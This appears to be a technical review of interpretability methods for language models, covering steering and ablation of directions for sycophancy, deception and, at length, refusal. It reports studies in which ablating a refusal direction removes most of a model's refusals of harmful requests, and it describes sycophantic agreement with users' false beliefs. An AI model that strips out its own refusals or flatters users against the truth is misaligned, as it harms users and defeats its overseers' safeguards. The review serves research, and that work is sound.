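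The researchers also used SYCON-Bench, in which a user repeats or implies a false belief over several turns. The sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by 0.14 with the sycophantic direction and 0.10 with the genuine one, so this measure hardly separates the two. Neither direction changed how often the model praised the user.

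Even if the two kinds of agreement respond to different directions, the model need not have a separate representation for each. It might instead have one signal for agreeing with the user and another for giving the correct answer. Sycophantic agreement then combines more agreement with less correctness, and genuine agreement combines more of both. If the two signals are equally strong, steering has these effects on the tendency to agree:

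| Change in the signals | When the user is wrong | When the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement +1, correctness −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Agreement −1, correctness −1 | 0 | −2 |

Weakening the correctness signal makes agreement more likely when the user is wrong. When the user is right, it makes agreement less likely, which cancels the effect of strengthening the agreement signal. Steering can therefore be perfectly selective even if both signals matter in every conversation. The two signals would also explain the angles. If they are perpendicular and the dataset has equal numbers of all four combinations of agreement and correctness, a cosine of 0.99 means the agreement signal is about 14 times as strong as the correctness signal, and a cosine of 0.07 means they are about equally strong.

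Researchers could test whether the sycophantic direction contains a general correctness signal by steering along it when the user expresses no opinion. If it does, the model should make more mistakes, but its answers should stay much the same if the direction affects only agreement with false claims.

### Orthogonal directions can still affect each other

Ablating one direction can change the score along another later in the model, even if the two are at right angles. The other score doesn't change at the same layer, but the next layer may mix the two directions. Suppose an activation is (4, 2), and the next layer adds half of the second number to the first, giving (5, 2). Ablating the second number leaves (4, 0), and the next layer then gives (4, 0), so the first number is 4 instead of 5.

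Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction in a language model to be orthogonal to the difference-of-means direction. They then ran the model on 128 harmful instructions and measured the cosine between each direction and the activations at every layer. Ablating either direction reduced the other's cosine with the activations in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions have *representational independence* if ablating either one leaves the strength of the other, measured as a cosine, unchanged at every layer examined. They searched for such directions by adding a training penalty for any change in these cosines, which produced a pair that barely affected each other.

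Representational independence measures only how two directions interact under ablation. The directions could still belong to the same mechanism, since both could feed into the same later computation. Cosine can also change when the raw score doesn't. For example, ablating the second coordinate of the activation (3, 4) leaves the first at 3, but the activation gets shorter, so its cosine with the first axis rises from 0.6 to 1. This effect is usually much smaller in thousands of dimensions, but reporting the raw scores as well would avoid it.

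Steering toward one behavior can also produce another because of interactions between layers. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Adding the direction for the rubber-duck style then made the model discourage friendships in up to 70% of replies. The same kind of steering did not have this effect on the model before this training.

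The researchers removed the friendship direction from the steering vector, in case the two directions overlapped. The model still discouraged friendships in up to 60% of replies. Both this figure and the earlier 70% are the highest rates over many layers and steering strengths, so the difference between them means little. But the effect clearly didn't depend on the overlap they removed. Later layers may have learned to produce the friendship signal whenever the rubber-duck signal is present.

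An experimenter could test this by ablating the friendship direction at every later layer while steering toward the rubber-duck style. In a similar comparison, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) removes other directions from either the steering vector or the activations during the run, then compares the remaining effect with a threshold from random directions. Removing a direction from the vector tests whether the two overlap, while removing it during the run tests whether the steering effect depends on it.

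### When the best detector is a poor control

Ying and colleagues tested whether the general and specific truth directions they had found could change a model's answers. They gave Llama-8B 1,024 factual questions, each with the right answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question, they subtracted the wrong answer's log-probability from the right answer's. Steering along the specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07.

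These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. Steering changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. The effects were largest when the model already strongly favored the right answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11 in the tenth of questions where it was most confident.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a superposition. If so, perhaps only the specific directions within it influence the output. They also raise the simpler possibility that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy reduced the difference even more than the general one did. A test with only factual questions favors directions trained on facts, so the general direction might do better on other tests. A cross-effect table with a column for each type of truth would show whether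 the general direction helps slightly with many types or not at all.

Galeone and colleagues compared a behavior for which detection and control coincide with one for which they don't. When asked for JSON, a data format, Gemma 2-2B normally wraps it in marks that set off code. A single direction, built from the model's output vocabulary, both detected and controlled these marks. Steering along it had no effect below a strength of 2.5 and removed the marks from every reply above 3.5. None of 100 random directions removed them.

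A direction built from words of refusal could make the model decline questions about invented things, but it distinguished invented things from real ones with an AUROC of only about 0.7. The directions that detected invented things almost perfectly had cosines of 0.12 and −0.06 with it. But a low cosine doesn't explain why steering fails. For the JSON marks, a direction computed from activations was also nearly perpendicular to the one that controlled them. Luikham likewise found that the direction that detected deception better did not always steer better. Experimenters therefore have to test directly whether a direction controls the behavior.

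### What a double dissociation supports

A double dissociation occurs when one intervention changes behavior A but not B, and another changes B but not A. Neuropsychologists have long used such results to argue that the brain has separate systems for different abilities. For example, one patient may lose the ability to read unfamiliar words while another loses the ability to read irregular ones.

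In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Tim Shallice pointed out that systems without separate modules can also produce double dissociations. If a single brain area contains a map of the visual field, damage at different points will leave patients blind in different parts of the field, although the whole area does the same job. A cone of directions in a language model could produce double dissociations in the same way.

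In 1988, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter criterion called *reversed association*. If two behaviors depend on a single quantity, and each always rises or always falls as the quantity increases, then a plot of one against the other never changes direction. No single such quantity can explain the data if the behaviors rise together under some interventions and move in opposite directions under others.

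The controlled steering results of Vennemeyer and colleagues don't meet this criterion. In Qwen3-30B, the rates of sycophantic and genuine agreement were roughly 0% and 50% without steering. On average, steering with the sycophantic direction moved them to 17% and 50%, and subtracting the genuine direction moved them to 0% and 41%. A curve that never falls can pass through all three points, so one quantity could explain them. The TruthfulQA results don't fit such a curve. Adding the sycophantic direction instead of the genuine one gave 2.0 points more sycophantic agreement but 2.8 points less genuine agreement. Differences this small need repeating before they can count as strong evidence.

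The strength of an intervention can also affect how separate two functions appear. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that changing the direction of activations did more damage to general text prediction, while changing their length did more damage to subject–verb agreement. At one strength, changing the length reduced agreement accuracy by 20.4%, and changing the direction reduced it by 1.6%. At twice that strength, the reductions were 33.5% and 12.4%, so the ratio shrank from about 13 to less than 3. The paper reasonably describes this as evidence of partial separation.

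Comparisons between different models provide even weaker evidence. Galeone and colleagues report a double dissociation between detecting invented things and refusing to answer questions about them. Gemma detected them but usually made up an answer, while Llama refused even though its detection direction was nearly perpendicular to its refusal direction. But Llama answered questions about real things, so its refusals must have depended on some information about which things were invented. The researchers may have measured a different direction from the one that carried this information.

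Even a convincing double dissociation supports a conclusion only about the layer where the experimenter intervened. In Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction in the early layers, and steering one without the other first became possible around layer 20. The two could therefore share an early stage and still respond separately to steering in later layers.

Similar effects are just as hard to interpret. If two directions produce identical rows in a cross-effect table, they might represent the same thing, or they might be separate signals that meet at a later stage. Saturation can also hide a difference. Suppose one direction raises the rate of lying to 95%, another to 96%, and both together to 98%. The second direction seems to add almost nothing, but the rate had little room left to rise. A better test of whether the effects add up would use weaker steering, with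 each direction alone raising the rate to about 30%.

### Effects through paths the model doesn't normally use

An intervention can also change a behavior by creating activations that ordinary text never produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen with *activation patching*, which copies part of an activation from one input to another.

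Suppose the activation is (4, 0) for lies and (0, 0) for honest answers. Nothing later in the model depends on the first number. The second number could change the answer, but it is always 0 in normal use. Copying the lie's score along the direction (0.71, 0.71), which combines the two numbers, into the honest activation gives (2, 2). The second number is now 2, so the model may lie, and the experimenter may conclude that the direction represents lying, even though the model normally uses neither number to decide whether to lie.

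Makelov and colleagues found examples of this problem in GPT-2, in the activations inside a layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. They argue that the problem is less likely in the activations passed from layer to layer, which most of the steering studies discussed here use.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, disagree that such results are illusions. They applied Makelov and colleagues' test to a direction from the original example that everyone accepts as genuine. The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on later computation. Only 20% of the genuine direction's effect survived, so that direction would have failed the test. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching in the feed-forward layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time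 in one of the two tasks. Their reply is a good reason not to rely on that test alone, but it doesn't show that an effective intervention must follow the model's usual path.

Interventions often produce unusual activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found this for several common methods, including ones that shift activations along a difference of means. The unusual part of an activation is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a path that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

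Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this misleads researchers by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching along it gives the intended answer. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the method's successes relied mainly on the hidden pathways when these pushed individual units outside their normal range. Measuring how far the patched activation was from natural ones didn't identify these cases. Holding later units within their normal range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared worked better.

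In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task when the researchers prevented the search from using the most obvious directions. The problem seems uncommon in some models but can be serious when an experimenter searches for additional directions. The check can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

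A stronger effect is not by itself better evidence that a direction represents a behavior, because training a direction to have a large effect can inflate that effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared trained directions with copying the whole activation, which involves no training. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching along one trained direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the activation must normally push the answer back by about twice the total effect. Training the direction to match the natural effect instead of maximising it removed most of the excess.

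## Refusal put through the tests

Refusal is a good complete example because researchers have applied most of these tests to it and the results disagree. In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed the differences between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, chose the candidate direction that controlled refusal best, and tested it on 100 requests of each kind. Adding this direction to Gemma 7B's activations made the model refuse to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

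The model's stated reason for refusing was harm, which fits the earlier point that such a direction could represent harmfulness as well as refusal. The data also didn't cover other reasons for declining, such as an incomplete question or a picture the model can't see. The first step shows that one direction can control refusals of harmful requests, but not what the direction represents or whether it applies to other refusals.

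### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In July 2025, Zhao and colleagues added the two missing cases, harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful requests had activations close to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn, their activations were closer to those of accepted harmless requests. Activations therefore group by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model is about to accept or refuse at the second.

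The directions from the two positions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, and adding either one makes models refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the allowed answers.

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
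| Make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | "No" |

The second row is better evidence because the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", while a direction that represented harm should have kept it at "Certainly". In the first row, the refusal direction only left an answer unchanged.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by triggering the words that models use when they refuse. It would still be separate from the harmfulness direction, but it might represent the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse.

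Reblitz-Richardson found a similar separation between refusal and moral judgment. In OLMo-3, ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to 0%, while the moral judgment score only fell from 0.75 to 0.73. The model's moral directions also formed before chat training, but its refusal direction differed greatly from the corresponding direction in the base model, with a cosine of 0.155. Noise can't explain this difference, since directions computed from separate halves of the data had a cosine of 0.99.

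So a contrast between harmful and harmless requests mixes at least two stages. The remaining steps test whether the later stage uses a single signal for declining, whatever the reason.

### Transfer between kinds of refusal

Evidence from different languages favors a single signal. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, report that a refusal direction from one language works in others. But this is an easy test for a single signal to pass, because translation changes the wording of a request but not the reason for refusing it.

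*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals made for safety reasons with refusals made because the model lacked knowledge. Probes trained on safety refusals detected knowledge refusals with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86, but probes trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with an accuracy of only 0.58 to 0.63. The paper concludes that knowledge refusals contain something more specific.

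That is possible, but noisier safety data or an unsuitable cut-off could produce the same asymmetry. The better of the two results alone shows that the two kinds share a readable signal. That signal could still be a cue such as the model's uncertainty, so the verdict at this step is partial sharing.

### A pooled direction that may not owe its success to pooling

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Seven concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four are responses to requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. For each kind, the researchers computed the difference of means between 32 requests that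 the model should decline and 32 ordinary ones.

They also built a mixed direction from all 11 kinds. Ablating it ended 70% to 87% of refusals, according to the paper's summary, while ablating most directions from a single kind ended far fewer. In Gemma, none of those ended more than 14%. The researchers take this as a sign of a shared core.

More data can't be the explanation, because some mixed directions came from 33 declined requests, barely more than the usual 32, and those built from 55 did slightly worse on average. But the detailed results don't support the summary either. The table shows the percentage of refusals that disappeared.

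| Direction ablated | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mixed" direction in the summary | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| Mix of 33 requests, average of five samples | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Mix of 55 requests, average of five samples | 27.0 | 29.6 | 43.3 |
| Selected safety requests only | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

The summary's figure for Qwen matches the result for the direction computed from safety requests alone. Its figures for Llama and Gemma match the results for the best of five samples of a mix that the researchers had filtered separately. The safety-only direction beat both unfiltered mixes in every model, so covering more kinds of refusal can't be what made a direction effective. Selection seems to matter more, since another direction from the same safety dataset ended only 2% of refusals in Gemma.

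The mix contained every kind of refusal on which the researchers evaluated the mixed direction, so even a reliable result would be an included test. A combination of unrelated directions could also pass, so pooling doesn't settle whether refusal has one representation or several.

### Eleven directions and the angles between them

In Gemma, the cosines between the 11 directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Hate speech and help with crimes were the closest pair. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for the other four kinds of refusal. The source dataset doesn't explain this grouping, because the safety requests from CoCoNot, which also supplied all four non-safety kinds, fell in the safety cluster.

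Joad and colleagues checked for sampling noise by drawing new samples of 32 declined and 32 ordinary requests. Directions for the same kind had average cosines of about 0.98 to 0.99. The check overstates this agreement for hate speech and professional advice, which had at most 50 declined requests each, so any two samples of 32 shared at least 14. But larger sets gave similar results, and a cosine near 0.98 is far above 0.5, so sampling noise does not explain the separation between these directions.

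Two other problems make the cosines harder to interpret. Ten of the 11 directions were computed using the same pool of ordinary requests, which can give them a shared component unrelated to refusal. Activations may also vary in few dimensions at the token just before a reply. Reblitz-Richardson measured 9 to 15 effective dimensions there in four other models, and cosines of 0.41 to 0.51 were within the range expected by chance in three of them. If Gemma is similar, the cosine of 0.4 between the clusters could be due to chance, but the values of 0.73 to 0.92 among five of the safety directions would still be meaningful.

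The direction also depends on the method used to compute it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a trained probe and a difference of means to compute directions for the same contrast, between refusals and wrong answers. The two directions had a cosine of 0.46, which puts them as far apart as the directions for many of Joad and colleagues' different kinds of refusal.

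A result in their appendix bears more directly on the question. They computed the direction between refused and answered requests separately for harmful and ordinary requests, which keeps harmfulness roughly constant within each comparison. The two directions had an average cosine of 0.28. Directions from separate halves of the data agreed at 0.86 for harmful requests and 0.77 for ordinary ones, so a cosine of about 0.81 would be expected if the two underlying directions were the same. The direction from the usual contrast, between refused harmful requests and answered ordinary ones, had a cosine of only 0.10 with the direction for refusing ordinary requests.

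This fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless requests are represented near refused harmful ones at the end of the prompt. The studies used different models and datasets, and requests that a model wrongly refuses may be unusual in other ways. But the result suggests that the standard "refusal direction" in Gemma consists largely of something other than the decision to refuse. Judging by the angles alone, refusal has several overlapping directions, some of which may represent reasons for refusing.

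### One strong axis, and cones around it

The cosines that Joad and colleagues published for Gemma are enough to calculate the spectrum of its 11 directions. The first axis accounts for 61% of their total squared length and the second for 17%, and the participation ratio is 2.4. All 11 directions have cosines of 0.56 to 0.97 with the first axis. The second axis mainly separates safety refusals from the rest.

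This is close to the pattern expected from a shared direction with additions, although the shared pool of ordinary requests could explain part of the first axis. Also, seven of the 11 kinds concern safety, and a list with more kinds of missing information would give a different spectrum.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Because every direction in these cones controls refusal of harmful requests, a cone can exist even if all refusals have the same representation. It therefore doesn't show that refusals for different reasons have different representations.

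The researchers also ablated several representationally independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. This had a larger effect than ablating one, while combining ordinary difference-of-means directions from different layers brought no improvement. These results are some evidence that the independent directions contribute separately to refusal. The researchers note, however, that training all the directions toward the same target outputs may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

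At this step, refusal has more than one direction even for harmful requests. Testing whether kinds of refusal differ requires changing one and measuring the effect on the others.

### Steering: do rates near 100% hide differences?

When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma strongly along any of the 11 directions, it refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should decline and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. The researchers describe the directions as one shared control knob because justified and unjustified refusals rise together.

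Differences between the directions can't be seen when refusal rates are this close to the maximum. At one moderate strength, the seven safety directions made Gemma refuse 56% to 82% of the ordinary requests, while the other four made it refuse 38% to 40%. The researchers acknowledge that the rates differ at lower strengths and converge at high strength.

But a single quantity driving refusal could also explain the difference, because the safety directions may contain more of it and so reach any given refusal rate at a lower strength. To test this, one could adjust each direction's strength until they all produced the same rate on one set of requests, then compare them on another. The existing data are too coarse for that, because even at the weakest strength reported, Gemma refused about 90% or more of the requests it should decline. The measurements also contain error. A run of Llama without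 steering gave rates of 44% and 26%, although the researchers had built the test set so that both would be 50%.

The wording of the refusals differs more clearly. In Gemma, steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals that all cited the model's nature or abilities. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced replies that the request was unclear (76%), and three of the safety directions produced only refusals that cited harm or ethics. Each figure comes from just 25 harmful requests. The pattern is weaker in the other two models, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced refusals about safety.

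The researchers also tried to rule out topic as the cause. They rewrote the requests used to derive a direction, keeping the subject the same but changing the reason for declining, and then steered the model with the new direction. In the clearest case, refusals that cited the model's abilities rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites moved the count by only 4 to 7, which could be chance, and two did not move it the intended way.

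The steering results support the idea that the 11 directions share an influence on whether the model refuses, and that they also affect how it explains itself. The results don't show that the directions are interchangeable.

### Removal depends on the kind of refusal

Joad and colleagues ablated a single safety direction in Gemma and tested each category of request separately. They used requests that Gemma had refused before the ablation, so a ceiling on the refusal rate didn't hide the effect. Afterward, Gemma still refused 0% to 15% of the requests in each of the seven safety categories and 34% to 45% in each of the other four.

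The researchers emphasise the refusals that survive ablation, and conclude that non-safety refusals rely on additional components. But more than half of the non-safety refusals also disappeared, which is hard to explain if they had nothing in common with safety refusals. In the pooled test, ablating the direction from selected safety requests ended 96% of safety refusals and 25% of the others in Gemma. In Qwen the figures were 92% and 76%, so selectivity varies greatly between models.

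Even the Gemma result could come from a single quantity, if the other refusals need less of it. A double dissociation would make that explanation less likely, and the Llama results seem to supply the half that Gemma lacks. Ablating Llama's direction for requests that treat the model as a person ended 44% of non-safety refusals and 6% of safety refusals. But ablating the hate-speech direction produced the same pattern, ending 37% and 10%. According to the table's caption, the test requests were also ones that Qwen had refused, so Llama might have answered some of them without any intervention.

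Removal therefore produces a single dissociation that is strong in one model. This is evidence against complete separation and against the view that every refusal depends equally on one direction.

### A shared core of features?

Joad and colleagues offer an explanation based on a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. These directions are called features. Most features are inactive on any given text, and people can often describe what activates a feature.

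For each of 11 kinds of refusal, the researchers ranked 16,384 features in Gemma by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered ordinary ones, and kept the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. Two random lists of that length would share only about 61. The researchers describe the shared features as a reusable core, with a tail of other features specific to certain styles or subjects.

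The size of this core may be partly an artifact. Few features are active at any one token, but each list had to contain 1,000. If fewer than 1,000 features were more active on refused requests, tied features would fill the remaining places, and these could be the same in every list. One reason to suspect this is that the directions for incomplete requests and for XSTest, a benchmark of unjustified refusals, had a cosine of −0.06, yet their lists shared about 800 to 900 features. A better test would use shorter lists, limited to features that were clearly more active on refused requests. It would also compare how strongly each kind of refusal activates the shared features, since two directions can use the same features in different proportions.

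Steering along an average of the top ten features for each kind raised refusals much more than steering along random features did, so some of the selected features influence refusal. Their labels are less dependable. A language model labelled one feature as requests for missing or external content when given examples from all the datasets, but as requests for malware and personal information when given only examples about crime.

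A shared core with specific additions remains plausible after this step, but the 11 lists are weak evidence for how large the core is.

### Refusing harm and refusing to disclose

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tested whether they could change Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests separately from its refusals of questions about its own hidden instructions and rules. They removed the features most associated with each kind of refusal and measured refusals by their wording.

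| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Requests about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Associated with harm | 55% | 100% |
| Associated with the model itself | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features left the rates unchanged. This pattern resembles the double dissociation that Joad and colleagues' data lacked, but the evidence for half of it is weak. A language model also rated each reply's compliance from 0 to 5. Removing the harm features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85 points (95% interval 0.30 to 1.50). Removing the other features raised compliance with requests about the model by only 0.20 points (95% interval −0.15 to 0.55). Most of the lost refusals had become deflections, in which the model changed the subject instead of saying "I cannot", so the intervention changed the form of the reply more than what the model disclosed.

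The small samples also weaken the claim that the other behavior stayed the same. With 20 requests per kind, 20 refusals out of 20 could still come from a true refusal rate of about 86%. Removing the harm features deeper in the model raised compliance for the other kind by 0.65 points, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.35. The two kinds may therefore share some processing at a later stage.

In the paper's main experiment, the researchers added the harm direction while Gemma answered ten requests about itself. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of words and phrases about danger, harm or legality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions instead gave a rate of at most 2.16. The word list included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase comes from more formulaic refusals.

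The reverse intervention had a smaller effect, raising the rate of phrases about being a language model from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens in replies to harmful requests. Khindkar and Povarova call the asymmetry roughly tenfold, but the rates rose by 7.8 per 100 tokens under the first intervention and 2.5 under the reverse, so the ratio is closer to three. The two word lists also differ in length and content, which makes any ratio hard to interpret.

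Their geometric argument is weaker than these experiments. They found a cosine of 0.68 between a trained harm direction and the difference of means for the same contrast, and inferred that the difference of means contains several components. But with ten requests per class, two methods can easily give different directions for one component. The interventions add to the evidence that a direction can change the stated reason for a refusal without changing the decision to refuse. They also give tentative evidence that removal can be selective both ways.

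### One decision with several reasons

The evidence best fits a layout that combines successive stages with a shared direction plus additions. A model represents features of the request, such as its harmfulness, and a later signal makes it decline. The directions that researchers compute just before the reply contain some of that signal, along with traces of the reason for declining, which shape the wording. This would explain why steering along any of the directions produces refusals, why the explanations differ, and why removing a safety direction affects other refusals less than safety refusals. This account is better supported for Gemma than for other models, because most of the detailed evidence comes from Gemma.

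The best case for a single representation is that there is one decision to refuse, and the directions differ only because each contrast also changes what the request is about and therefore the reason for refusing. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk while refusal directions are more consistent, as this account predicts. The effects of a safety direction on other kinds of refusal also support it.

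The strongest evidence that refusal has several representations is the selective removals and the cosine of 0.28 between the directions for refusing harmful requests and refusing ordinary ones. If refusal were a single decision, holding harmfulness constant should have made these directions more alike, but they were less similar than most pairs of the original 11 directions. A model might learn one habit of declining dangerous requests and another of asking for missing information, and a classifier would label both as refusal.

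An experiment could separate these accounts by holding the reason constant. For each of four reasons (harm, lack of ability, missing information and confidentiality), researchers would collect closely matched pairs of requests, one refused and one answered. The difference of means between the refused and answered requests would give a direction for each reason that contains little besides the refusal itself. The researchers would then steer along each direction on new requests of all four kinds that the model normally answers, at a strength that raises the refusal rate to about 70% on the kind of request the direction came from. This steering only adds refusals, so the experiment doesn't require making a model comply with harmful requests. About 90 requests for each combination of direction and request kind would usually be enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 70% from one of 50%.

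If refusal is one decision, each kind's direction should raise refusals about equally on all four kinds, once the kinds are matched for how readily the model refuses them. A direction pooled from three kinds should also work as well on the fourth as the fourth's own direction. If refusal is several decisions, each direction should work best on its own kind, and the pooled direction should have little effect on the kind left out.
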